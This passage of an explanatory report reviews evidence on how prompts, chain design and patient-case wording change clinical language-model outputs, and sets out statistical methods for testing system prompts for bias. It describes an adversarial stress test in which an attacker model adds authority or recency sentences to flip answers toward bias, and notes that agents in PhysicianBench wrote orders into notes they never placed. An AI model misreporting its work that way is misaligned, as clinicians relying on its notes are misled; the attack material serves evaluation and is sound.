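The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the model stayed green when it should have warned. Safety reports from the 2025 study include three such cases, including one involving a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In the same study, an infant with low oxygen died after several red alerts that the clinician may never have seen, because the alerts did not yet appear reliably.

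The two studies also can't isolate the prompt's effect, because clinicians had either the whole package of model, prompt, interface and training or none of it. Nobody compared two versions of the wording, so Penda can't tell from the results whether a stricter rule on histories would have caught more errors or only annoyed more clinicians. The 2025 study comes closest to such a comparison, because the reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% in the main period. Penda had edited the prompts by then, but it had also made the software faster and begun coaching, and the difference may partly be chance.

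A comparison would be fairly easy in shadow mode, where the software could run a second prompt on the same visits without showing clinicians its alerts, and record which alerts changed. This would use real patient visits, unlike experiments on written cases, but it would not show how clinicians respond to the new alerts.

### A similar test in Nigeria

The ratings in both Kenyan studies relied heavily on written records. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found a way to check such ratings. At two clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and compared the two plans without being told which was which. (A software error revealed the order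 for the first 169 patients, so the researchers left those out of the physicians' ratings.)

After receiving the feedback, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported that the feedback improved care in 95% of visits. The physicians who had seen the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, which is no measurable difference.

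For 59 selected patients, academic physicians also compared the plans using only written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics had more training, so they may have been right, particularly about patients with high blood pressure. But the gap is a reason for caution about the Kenyan ratings, because a plan can look better on paper without being better for the patient.

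The Nigerian health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Fifty-three percent of the model's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. The health workers followed about a third of all recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so their choices were only slightly better than random. In Kenya, the panel complained that clinicians rejected too much good advice. The two findings are compatible, since people who choose almost at random will reject a lot of good advice when most of the advice is good.

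This study did not vary its prompt either, but it shows a prompt falling short of its purpose. The researchers had worked at length on the wording to get short replies that would not lead to excessive testing, yet the model still suggested nearly four changes per patient. Malaria tests fell slightly, from 54% of patients to 50%, but urine tests rose from 7.6% to 11.6% and anaemia tests from 9.1% to 14.5%. Of the additional tests, only one urine test and one anaemia test came back positive.

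Health workers could misapply sound advice from the model. In one case, the advice was to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria medicine. The patient's test later came back positive.

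## Controlled tests of prompts and chains on clinical tasks

The studies in Kenya and Nigeria tested whole products, while experiments on written cases can isolate the effect of a single instruction or extra step, because researchers can change one thing and run the same case again. They may change the operator's instructions, a detail in the patient's case, or the arrangement of the model calls. Papers often call all of these prompt effects, since everything reaches the model as text. However, an operator can rewrite its own instructions and rearrange its chain, but it can't stop a nurse from calling a patient a "frequent flyer" in the record.

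### Changes to the operator's prompt

Esmaeilzadeh (2025), in *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, compared six styles of prompt on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With each style, each model answered five written cases, from a simple urinary infection to a family's dispute over a feeding tube. The plainest style only asked for a diagnosis and treatment. A "safety-first" style told the model to consider all risks and contraindications before recommending anything, and a reflective style asked it what biases and uncertainties might affect its judgement. Six clinicians scored the 90 responses on a 110-point scale.

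The reflective style averaged 73.2 points, the safety-first style 72.1 and the plain style 64.8. The study reports critical safety concerns in 8.9% of safety-first responses and 16.2% of plain ones, a reduction of 45%. But each style produced only 15 responses, so the possible rates rise in steps of about 6.7% (6.7%, 13.3%, 20% and so on), and neither published figure can be a share of responses. The difference between them would equal about one response in 15. The paper also reports gender bias in its cardiovascular cases, although the only patient it lists with chest pain is a 45-year-old man.

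The scores are somewhat better evidence than the safety rates. However, the reflective answers were longer (847 words on average, against 612), and clinicians could probably recognise an answer that discussed its own biases, even without labels. The researcher typed the prompts into ordinary chat windows, so the experiment doesn't show how the same text would work in a system prompt.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) provides more convincing evidence that wording matters. GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from the transcripts of 25 mock consultations, and two doctors checked every sentence. They counted an invented or omitted fact as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Across 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, 1.5% of the sentences in the notes contained something invented,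 and the notes wrongly left out 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts.

One revision of the prompt reduced major inventions from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10 across all 25 notes. The old version included the warning "every decision you take is life or death". The new one removed that warning, changed the note template, and added style rules, including instructions to keep quantities and to record the absence of important symptoms.

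Any of these changes could have caused the improvement, but a second series of experiments, in which the model filled in a fixed form instead of writing free text, suggests it was the style rules. When the researchers added almost the same rules, along with smaller edits, major omissions fell from 61 to 0. Telling a model which facts to record probably helps more than telling it how much depends on them.

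The size of these gains is less certain, because Asgari and colleagues revised their own product's prompts after seeing the errors and then tested them on the same consultations. A fair test would need new consultations. Their comparison with human doctors also favors GPT-4. They cite earlier research that found about one error and four omissions per human-written note, but compare these figures with only the major errors in GPT-4's notes. When minor omissions are included, notes written with the revised prompt still left out an average of 3.4 facts.

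An instruction can also have opposite effects on different groups of patients. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o assign emergency patients to one of five triage levels based on how soon they needed care. In one version, they added "Think carefully step by step" to the system prompt. They scored the answers for 580 Korean patients against a later expert consensus, and the answers for 1,000 US patients against the triage nurses' original decisions.

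| | Korean patients rated too urgent | Korean patients rated not urgent enough | US patients rated too urgent | US patients rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 35.2% | 12.8% | 11.4% | 31.8% |
| With the line | 39.9% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 34.0% |

The model was already more cautious than the Korean experts and less cautious than the US nurses, and the extra line widened both gaps. The shifts are small, and chance may explain part of them. Still, an operator that tested the line only on the Korean records would conclude that it makes triage more cautious, and one that tested it only on the US records would conclude the opposite.

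The system prompt for the US patients always called the model an expert on the triage scale, so the study can't show what a clinician role adds. It also didn't test an instruction such as "when in doubt, choose the higher rating".

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested a cautious instruction in the system prompt, though for privacy rather than triage. They gave 15 models 81 requests that no model could fulfil without breaking US or European privacy rules. Without a warning, the models fulfilled them 86% of the time. A system message telling them to fulfil the request while strictly following all privacy regulations reduced this to 67%. Those two instructions were incompatible, so a plain order to refuse such requests might have worked better.

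### Details in the patient's case

A single phrase in a patient's record can change which patient an AI model prioritises. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center, which used emergency records from two US hospitals. The researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked several models which one to prioritise. When given neutral clinical information, the models picked the patient who later got worse well over half the time.

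The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and repeated the question, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department turned choices away from that patient in every model and at both hospitals. The highest rate for any combination of model and hospital was 9.4% of comparisons. For a history of psychiatric emergencies, the highest rate was 9.5%.

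The researchers judged the models against patients' actual outcomes, an unusually good reference, rather than against another person's rating. But they added each detail only to the patient who later got worse, so any detail that lowers a model's estimate of urgency counts as harmful, even if it is generally a reasonable sign of lower risk.

Comparing wordings avoids this problem. The researchers expressed the same idea neutrally, for example as an established patient with several chronic conditions, and in stigmatising language. The stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Since the two versions convey much the same information, medical relevance can't easily justify the difference. In a chain, a summarising step could introduce such wording, as in the earlier example of the word "anxious".

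When models chose between two patients, adding race, language or insurance status did not produce consistent harmful shifts. This may not settle the question of demographic bias in triage, because the results varied a lot between models and the task was simpler than managing a full waiting room. No hospital was using the models' choices.

However, Lee and colleagues found large demographic differences in some models. They wrote 12 versions of each of 190 real emergency patients' records, covering two sexes and six racial groups, with identical clinical facts. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest average triage levels. The researchers also ran four models with a longer prompt that included triage guidelines and asked for reasoning.

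| Model | Largest gap with the short prompt, in triage levels | Largest gap with the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.08 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | Not tested |

GPT-4o mini assigned Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, where a lower number means more urgent. The gap is two-thirds of a level, though Lee and colleagues call it nearly a full level. Their figures show White men with the lowest priority in only three of the seven models, tied with Asian men in one of those, though they write that this was true of all the models.

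Some of these models favoured groups that often receive worse care in practice, which is surprising. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they did not test this. They treat any difference by sex or race as bias because the US triage guidelines contain no explicit rules for either. That is reasonable for race, but sex sometimes matters medically, as with abdominal pain.

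The longer prompt reduced the gaps considerably. It is unclear whether the reasoning or the guidelines caused the reduction, because the prompt contained both. On the 1,000 US records, however, GPT-4o's agreement with the nurses fell from 57% with the short prompt to 51% with the longer one. The nurses were not always right, so this drop may overstate the loss of accuracy, but an operator that looked only at the demographic gaps would miss it.

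Pan and colleagues report far higher rates of bias than either of these experiments. They started from 415 health scenarios and recorded each model's first answer. Another model then read that answer and looked for the change most likely to produce a different, biased one. It could use four kinds of change:

| Change to the case | Answers that became biased |
|---|---|
| One sentence appealing to authority, habit, a recent case or a similar mental shortcut | 81.1% |
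| An emotional tone in the patient's words | 24.1% |
| A new social identity for the patient | 24.0% |
| A different language or style of speech | 23.9% |

The 81% is a stress-test result and says little about how often such a sentence would change an answer in a clinic. Pan and colleagues list six mental shortcuts that the attacking model could use. Suppose each would change a quarter of the answers, independently of the others. An attacker that always knew which one would work could then change

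1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 82%

of the answers. A real attacker would choose less well, so the individual sentences in the study were probably more effective than that. But the calculation shows how much the freedom to choose can raise a rate.

Comparing the rows is more informative, since the attacker could also choose among several identities, emotions and styles. Remarks about what colleagues think or what happened to a recent patient, which are common in referral letters, seem to affect these models more than the patient's identity does. An operator that checks its product only for demographic bias could therefore miss a larger problem.

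In an earlier study, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) added fixed sentences such as "Recently, there was a patient with similar symptoms" to 1,273 exam questions, and GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average. The newer study used an attacker that adapts and open scenarios with no single correct answer, which gives a model less basis for keeping its answer.

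### Changes to the chain

Splitting a task into steps can do more damage than careful wording repairs. In one of their experiments on clinical notes, Asgari and colleagues added a step that reduced the transcript to a list of short facts, and GPT-4 then wrote the note from the list. They compared this with the structured prompt they had used before its revision:

| Errors in 25 notes | Note written directly | Facts extracted first |
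|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 4 | 25 |
| Minor inventions | 5 | 29 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 |

This one experiment produced 54 of the 191 inventions that the doctors found across all 18 experiments. As at the hypothetical clinic, a later step couldn't restore what the list left out, which probably explains the rise in omissions. The inventions are harder to explain, but GPT-4 may have had to guess how isolated facts fitted together without the surrounding conversation. The researchers dropped the design. An operator who judged the extraction step only by how neat the list looked might have kept it.

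*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) found the opposite for stroke treatment. It compared a chain of specialised calls with a single model, using six models, and the chain had lower average rates of invention (20.6% against 33.6%) and omission (24.5% against 38.5%). The rates in the two studies aren't comparable, but the difference in direction is plausible. A clinical note has to preserve most of what the patient said, so condensing it at any step is risky. A recommendation for stroke treatment depends on fewer facts, and a separate step can be devoted to finding them.

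An extra step can also improve one measure of accuracy and worsen another. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage* (2025), Gaber, Shaik and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the symptoms and vital signs of 2,000 real emergency patients. In a second version, software first searched 30 million medical abstracts and added relevant text to the model's input.

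With the search, the share of the 2,000 patients who received exactly the right triage level rose from 64.4% to 65.8%, an increase of 27 patients. Gaber and colleagues also used a looser measure that allows a rating one level too urgent as a precaution, except that the most critical patients must be rated exactly. On this measure, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with 105 more patients rated outside the acceptable range.

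A rating outside that range was either not urgent enough, which can delay care, or at least two levels too urgent, which can make other patients wait longer. The two accuracy rates don't show which of these mistakes became more common. Reporting only exact accuracy would have made the change look like an improvement.

### A second model for the final judgement

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, varied the patient's account, the instructions and the structure of the chain in one study, so the sizes of their effects are easy to compare. GPT-4o mini played patients based on 1,273 medical exam questions. Six other models each held a three-round consultation with every patient and then chose one of four answers. In the biased version, the patient was convinced of a wrong answer and stressed the facts that supported it,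 without leaving out the others.

The biased patients lowered accuracy by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 25%, which is what random guessing would achieve.

Zuo and colleagues first tried to fix this with instructions. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with biased patients by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered accuracy in four of the six models, by up to 7 points, even though that instruction seems better suited to the problem.

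They then split the task between two models. The first model still talked to the patient, but o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, read the transcript and chose the answer. The table shows each design's accuracy with the biased patient, then how many points it lost compared with an ordinary patient.

| Model that talked to the patient | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with o1-mini | Points lost to bias alone | Points lost to bias with o1-mini |
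|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0% | 63.7% | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | 65.8% | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 67.2% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | 67.3% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 72.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 75.5% | 7.0 | 5.5 |

The second model helped much more than any instruction, except with GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues report that it restored about 90% to 140% of the accuracy lost to bias in the other five models. The measure can exceed 100% because it doesn't separate resistance to bias from the second model's greater general accuracy on medical questions, which also improves results when the patient is not biased. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the first model, the two-model design restored 99% of the original loss by this measure, but it still scored almost 15 points lower with biased patients (63.7%) than with ordinary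 ones (78.5%).

The last two columns are therefore a better guide to resistance. By that measure, the second model reduced the effect of bias by one-fifth to three-fifths in five cases and increased it in the sixth.

Much of the remaining loss seems to arise when one model passes its transcript to another. When o1-mini talked to the biased patients itself, it scored 85.1%, 2.1 points lower than with ordinary patients. When it read another model's transcript, it scored at most 75.5%. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the transcript carries the biased framing forward, and that weaker models reinforce it during the conversation. The transcript also contains the first model's replies, so the second model may read replies that agree with the patient. A follow-up experiment could remove those replies and pass on only the patient's words, though that might also remove useful questions.

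The simulated patients were more difficult than most real patients. They held on to a wrong diagnosis throughout, and GPT-4o mini had helped pick the most misleading one available. They also described their symptoms in textbook terms. The researchers call the experiment a stress test and say it may overestimate the effect in routine conversations. The first six models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the two most capable, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, lost the least performance on their own.

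### Agents working in patient records

Exam questions supply all the relevant facts in a paragraph, whereas a doctor often has to find them across years of records. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work, using 100 tasks built from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. An agent had to search a patient's record, interpret the findings, place orders and write a note, which took 27 tool calls on average.

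Twelve models attempted each task three times. The tasks had 670 checks in total, an average of 6.7 each, and a run succeeded only if it passed every check for its task. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, at 46.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7%. GPT-5.5 may still have passed most of its checks, since a model that passed each one independently 89% of the time would complete an average task only 46% of the time.

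GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three runs. Given its average success rate of 46.3%, it would have done so for only about 10% (0.463³) if every task had been equally difficult, so it handled some tasks reliably and others hardly at all. An operator could therefore learn little from the average about how well the model would perform in a particular use.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a proton-pump inhibitor, a medicine that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. A later step that relied on this description could recommend a second proton-pump inhibitor, and its reasoning would look sound to anyone who had not checked the medication list. Liu and colleagues found that errors carried over from earlier work were the main cause of failed checks on the written notes for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

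Across all 12 models, half of the failed checks concerned clinical reasoning, and only 12% concerned finding data. When the researchers examined the two best models more closely, they found few wrong conclusions. More often, an agent had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Similarly, omissions outnumbered inventions in Asgari and colleagues' notes.

PhysicianBench is closer to live use than the other experiments here, because its records come from real patients and its agents place orders through the type of interface hospitals use. But the researchers altered dates and some clinical values to protect privacy, and each agent worked alone from a written list of requirements. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians made the decisions.

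A clinician reviewing these agents' work would also need to check that the orders described in the notes had been placed. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed a check on placing orders, they had usually written the correct action in the note but never created the order. A doctor who read only the note would assume that the test or prescription had been ordered.

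## Testing a system prompt for bias

Neither study of AI Consult compared two wordings of its prompts, although an operator can do this with only the prompt, the model and a set of cases. For the invented clinic, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Write down the outcome and the reference before looking at any results. Here the outcome is whether a patient gets a same-day call, and the reference is the nurses' decision on the same message.
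2. Freeze everything except the prompt, including the model's settings and the other steps in the chain. Use a dated release of the model, not a name that its developer can redirect to a newer version.
3. Collect real messages, including plenty near the cut-off, and write matched copies that differ only in the patient's group.
4. Run every message with the live prompt and with a minimal prompt that contains only the task and the output format.
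5. Remove or reword one instruction at a time and run the messages again.
6. Run each version several times to find out how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

The test needs to measure which way a prompt shifts predictions, as well as their accuracy. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) found prompts that pushed predictions towards one label without making them more accurate overall. If a new prompt at the clinic lowered 30 ratings, correcting 15 that were too high and making 15 correct ones too low, accuracy would stay the same.

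Researchers often find it hard to change one thing while holding everything else constant. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a chatbot that helped people reflect on their careers. The trial team rewrote the chatbot's prompt between two studies because participants had found it repetitive. The second study also had different participants, so either change could explain the chatbot's new behaviour. The experiment on the placement of users' identities had a similar problem.

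### A paired test on 1,000 messages

Suppose the clinic rewrites its rating prompt and runs 1,000 messages through the old and new versions. A message counts as urgent if its rating is 4 or 5.

| | Urgent with the new prompt | Not urgent with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent with the old prompt | 60 | 40 |
| Not urgent with the old prompt | 20 | 880 |

The new prompt lowers the urgency of 40 messages and raises that of 20. The other 940 get the same result from both prompts, so they reveal nothing about the direction of the change. If the new wording had no tendency either way, the 60 changes should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

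χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67

where b is the number of messages that became less urgent and c the number that became more urgent. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01), so the new prompt very probably does lower urgency.

The net shift is 20 fewer calls, or two percentage points, which is the new prompt's bias relative to the old one. The number of patients who get a different decision, here 60, also matters. A prompt that removed 60 patients from the list and added 60 others would have no net shift and a McNemar's statistic of zero, yet 120 patients would get a different decision.

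The test does not show which prompt is better. To find out, nurses can read the 60 changed messages without knowing which prompt gave which result. They can skip the other 940, since both prompts gave the same result on those. Suppose the nurses side with the old prompt on 35 messages and with the new one on 25. The same formula gives 100/60 = 1.67 (p ≈ 0.2), so the clinic would have good evidence that the new prompt lowers urgency but only weak evidence that it makes more mistakes.

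The overall result can also hide a much larger shift in one group of patients:

| Patients | Messages | Urgency lowered | Urgency raised | Net shift, in percentage points | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 800 | 22 | 18 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 65 and over | 200 | 18 | 2 | −8.0 | 12.8 |

Older patients account for 16 of the net loss of 20 calls, although they sent only a fifth of the messages. The clinic should compare the two age groups directly, because a significant result in only one group is weak evidence that they differ, as the groups may just be different sizes. Among older patients, 90% of the changes lowered the urgency, compared with 55% among younger ones. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

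The clinic should choose the groups in advance. If it tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The clinic also needs enough messages. With 100 messages and the same rates of change, urgency would fall in four and rise in two, and the statistic would be only 0.67, which an operator could easily misread as proof that the prompt is harmless.

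### Separating the prompt's effect from chance

Some of the 60 changes may be due to random variation rather than the new wording. Suppose the clinic runs the old prompt twice and the results for 30 messages change between runs. Because both runs use the same prompt, these results should move up about as often as down. Random variation therefore increases the number of changed cases but not, on average, the net shift.

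The clinic has to repeat the runs to find out which messages the prompt really affects. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion, had influenced an answer by removing it and asking the question four more times. The paper counted the information as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with the information present and gave it at most once in the four runs without it. It counted the information as not influential if the suggested answer came up at least three times without it, and left out questions where the suggested answer came up twice.

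Four runs are too few for borderline cases. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer half the time whether or not it sees the suggestion. The rule will still call the suggestion influential in

0.5 × 5/16 ≈ 16%

of such cases, because at most one match in four tries has a probability of 5/16. Messages near the clinic's cut-off behave much like this, so they need more runs than the rest.

However, extra runs don't count as extra patients. If the clinic ran each message five times and entered every run separately, it might get 200 falls and 100 rises, and McNemar's statistic would increase from 6.67 to 33.3 with no new messages. The clinic should first combine the runs for each message, for example by taking the majority result.

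### Removing one instruction at a time

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses removal in its simplest form, dividing a prompt into three parts, removing each in turn, sampling five answers and counting how many had changed. In one example, the prompt asked how many hours a jigsaw puzzle would take and told the model to report a smaller number than it had calculated. The model gave the correct answer, 1, all five times. Removing the instruction changed nothing because the model had been ignoring it. Someone who only read the prompt would probably have picked that instruction as the main source of bias.

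Removing the part about converting units changed most answers to 60, the number of minutes, because the task depended on that part. A high rate of changed answers may therefore mean that a line is necessary rather than biased, so the operator has to check whether the answers moved toward or away from the reference. Rewording a necessary line is usually more informative than deleting it.

Removal can also miss lines that do matter. Suppose the clinic's prompt contains both "avoid alarming patients" and "keep a reassuring tone", and the service picks the following numbers of patients for a call:

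| | Without "keep a reassuring tone" | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Without "avoid alarming patients" | 100 | 80 |
| With it | 80 | 80 |

Removing either line from the full prompt changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time test would clear both. Removing both restores 20 calls. The lines interact:

interaction = result with both − (result with neither + effect of each alone) = 80 − (100 − 20 − 20) = 20

*Beyond Recall* (2026) tested a prompt that contained a long description of a person's behaviour. In 16 cases where the description had greatly improved an answer, the researchers replaced the sentence that seemed responsible with neutral filler of the same length. They found no clear effect, probably because the description made the same point in several places. But they had picked each sentence by how much its wording overlapped with the question, so they may sometimes have removed the wrong one.

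The same difficulty arises with the facts of a case. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models of the same type as Jev, which return probabilities instead of text, on short descriptions of possible strokes. Removing any single word lowered the model's score by less than 0.01, because the remaining signs of stroke were enough to keep it high. As a result, some filler words ranked above the real signs. Methods that removed words in many combinations ranked the three main signs highest.

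### Varying several instructions together

A full factorial design tests every combination of instructions. If each of k instructions can be present or absent, the prompt has 2ᵏ versions, so five instructions require 32 versions and ten require 1,024. When that is too many, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a fractional design, which runs a carefully chosen subset. For three instructions A, B and C, an operator could run four of the eight versions: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three. Each instruction is then present in half the versions tested, but the operator cannot distinguish the effect of A from an interaction between B and C.

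In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of output format, assigned role and urgency, with three options for each. They ran the 27 resulting prompts on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models. One combination asked for output in JSON (a structured data format), assigned an expert role and stressed the importance of the task. With that prompt, GPT-4o mini, the most affected model, scored 12.2 percentage points lower than the sum of the separate effects would predict.

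GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% of the problems with none of the three and 73.2% with all three combined, a difference of one problem. Adding up their separate effects had predicted 85.4%, so the combination cancelled the expected gains but did almost no harm compared with the bare prompt.

The evidence for the interaction is also weaker than it looks. Jadhav and colleagues ran each prompt only once, and their prediction subtracts the bare prompt's score twice. If that one run was 3 points too low by chance, all eight predictions for combinations of three would be 6 points too high. They found a significant difference between the best single instruction and the worst combination using McNemar's test, but picking extremes after seeing the scores exaggerates the difference. The difference between JSON alone and JSON with the role and urgency added was not significant (p = 0.076). The two GPT-4.1 models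 showed no consistent interaction, so even a real effect might disappear when an operator changes models.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) gives some support for simpler tests. It tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to agents: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review. For a small Llama model answering questions that require several facts, adding up the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation between combinations. Including interactions between pairs of components worsened predictions for combinations left out of the fit. However, access to tools had by far the largest effect, which makes a simple sum fit well. Some components also helped in one combination and hurt in another.

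A sensible compromise for most operators is to remove lines one at a time, then remove related lines as a group, and use the full design only for the few lines that still look suspicious. The clinic would start with every line about tone.

### Methods that attribute an answer to parts of a prompt

Prompt attribution scores each part of a prompt by its influence on the output. One common score is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a part over every order in which the parts could be added. At the clinic, "avoid alarming patients" reduces calls by 20 if it is added first and has no effect if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −10. The line about tone has the same value, and together they account for all 20 lost calls.

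Regression offers another way to divide the effect. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, fitted the model

y = β₀ + Σ βⱼ xⱼ + e

where y is the score for one version of the prompt, xⱼ is 1 if part j is present and 0 if it is absent, βⱼ is that part's estimated effect, and e is the remaining error. They gave two open models 8,192 versions of a prompt that ended in "3+2=". The separate parts explained 72% of the variation for one model and 77% for the other. Wrong worked examples lowered the probability of the right answer, as expected, but the effects of helpful and misleading instructions were inconsistent. The method therefore works fairly well on a toy problem, although even there about a quarter of the variation remained unexplained.

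*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) accounts for interactions between parts of the input. It hides random parts, records how the output changes, and trains a simpler model to predict the changes. On reviews, question-answering and image captions, it predicted the original model's outputs about 20% better than a method that scores each part separately. It also needed about a tenth as many model calls as an earlier method that handles interactions.

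Butler and colleagues still needed many model calls in their tests, between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n for an input with n parts. A system prompt of 40 sentences would need roughly 430 to 1,700 calls for each patient message, which is practical for a few disputed decisions but not for 1,000 messages a week. Butler and colleagues did not test system prompts, and hiding half of a prompt's sentences could make a model behave in ways that no real edit would.

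*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these calls by training a small separate model on a product's past prompts and answers. For GPT-4o mini, the sentence this small model ranked highest was also among the top choices of five language models 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the language model. The researchers acknowledge that this agreement does not confirm that the sentence influenced the answer. Their method could help an operator decide what to remove first in a paired test.

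### Retesting after every change

A test result applies to one prompt on one model, so operators need to retest when either changes. They also need to test widely. The best-documented example of why is the word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026. It passed several weeks of checks before release, and only a broader set of checks revealed the 3% drop.

Small test sets miss drops of this size. If a three-point drop on 200 tasks consists of ten new failures and four new successes, McNemar's statistic is 36/14 = 2.57 (p ≈ 0.11), and most teams would release the change.

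Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines to measure their effects. It will use lines written for one model only with that model, and gradually release changes that might make the product less capable. More of its staff will use the exact version that customers have, which would help with problems like xAI's in July 2025, when software added old instructions to the prompt.

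Operators should retest when the model changes, even if the prompt stays the same, since the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 differed so much. They also need some new cases each time. If the clinic edits its prompt until it passes on the same 1,000 messages, the prompt may work only for those messages.

### What an outside auditor can find out

An auditor without the prompt can still send matched messages through a product and compare the results by group. This could show that the clinic's service gives older patients fewer calls, but not whether the prompt, the model or another step is the cause. If the auditor knows which model the product uses and can buy access to it, running the same messages with a minimal prompt narrows the cause to something the operator added. The auditor should send both messages in a pair at about the same time, in case the operator changes the prompt during the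 test.

Asking a model what influenced its answer is a poor substitute for testing. When Zhou and colleagues asked eleven leading models to name any outside information their answers had relied on, nine named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of case was 66%, the best of the eleven, compared with 50% for guessing. Special training raised this average to at least 85% for four open models. The improvement partly carried over to some kinds of information absent from the training, but the researchers do not list notes in the system prompt among them.

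Few operators publish their prompts, which would make auditing easier. Anthropic and xAI do publish the prompts for their own chatbots. *Who Controls the Conversation?* gathered 1,309 prompts in July 2025, but only 32 came from official channels, and 17 of those were templates that Microsoft offers to operators. xAI's public files include an edit history, which shows that xAI added and removed lines about political incorrectness and independent analysis on July 9, 12 and 15, 2025. An auditor who tested Grok at the start of that week would have tested a different version from the one available at the end.

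The same paper surveyed 109 people, most of whom used AI at least weekly. Of these, 89% were interested in some transparency about system prompts, including 21% who said it depended on the situation, such as whether an answer concerned medical or legal decisions. The complete prompt was the most popular format, with 27% of choices, followed by a summary with 23%. Participants saw real examples of prompts before answering, which may have increased their interest. The sample is also too small to represent users in general.

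Many of them also accepted objections to publication, with 73% citing security risks as a valid objection and 57% citing the potential for misuse. Operators share both worries and want to protect their work from competitors. Misuse would be a problem for the clinic because a patient who knew which words produced a same-day call could use them to jump the queue.

Current rules mostly provide for disclosure to buyers and regulators rather than the public. A July 2025 US executive order on language models bought by federal agencies bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements that users have not asked for and cannot readily see. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts.

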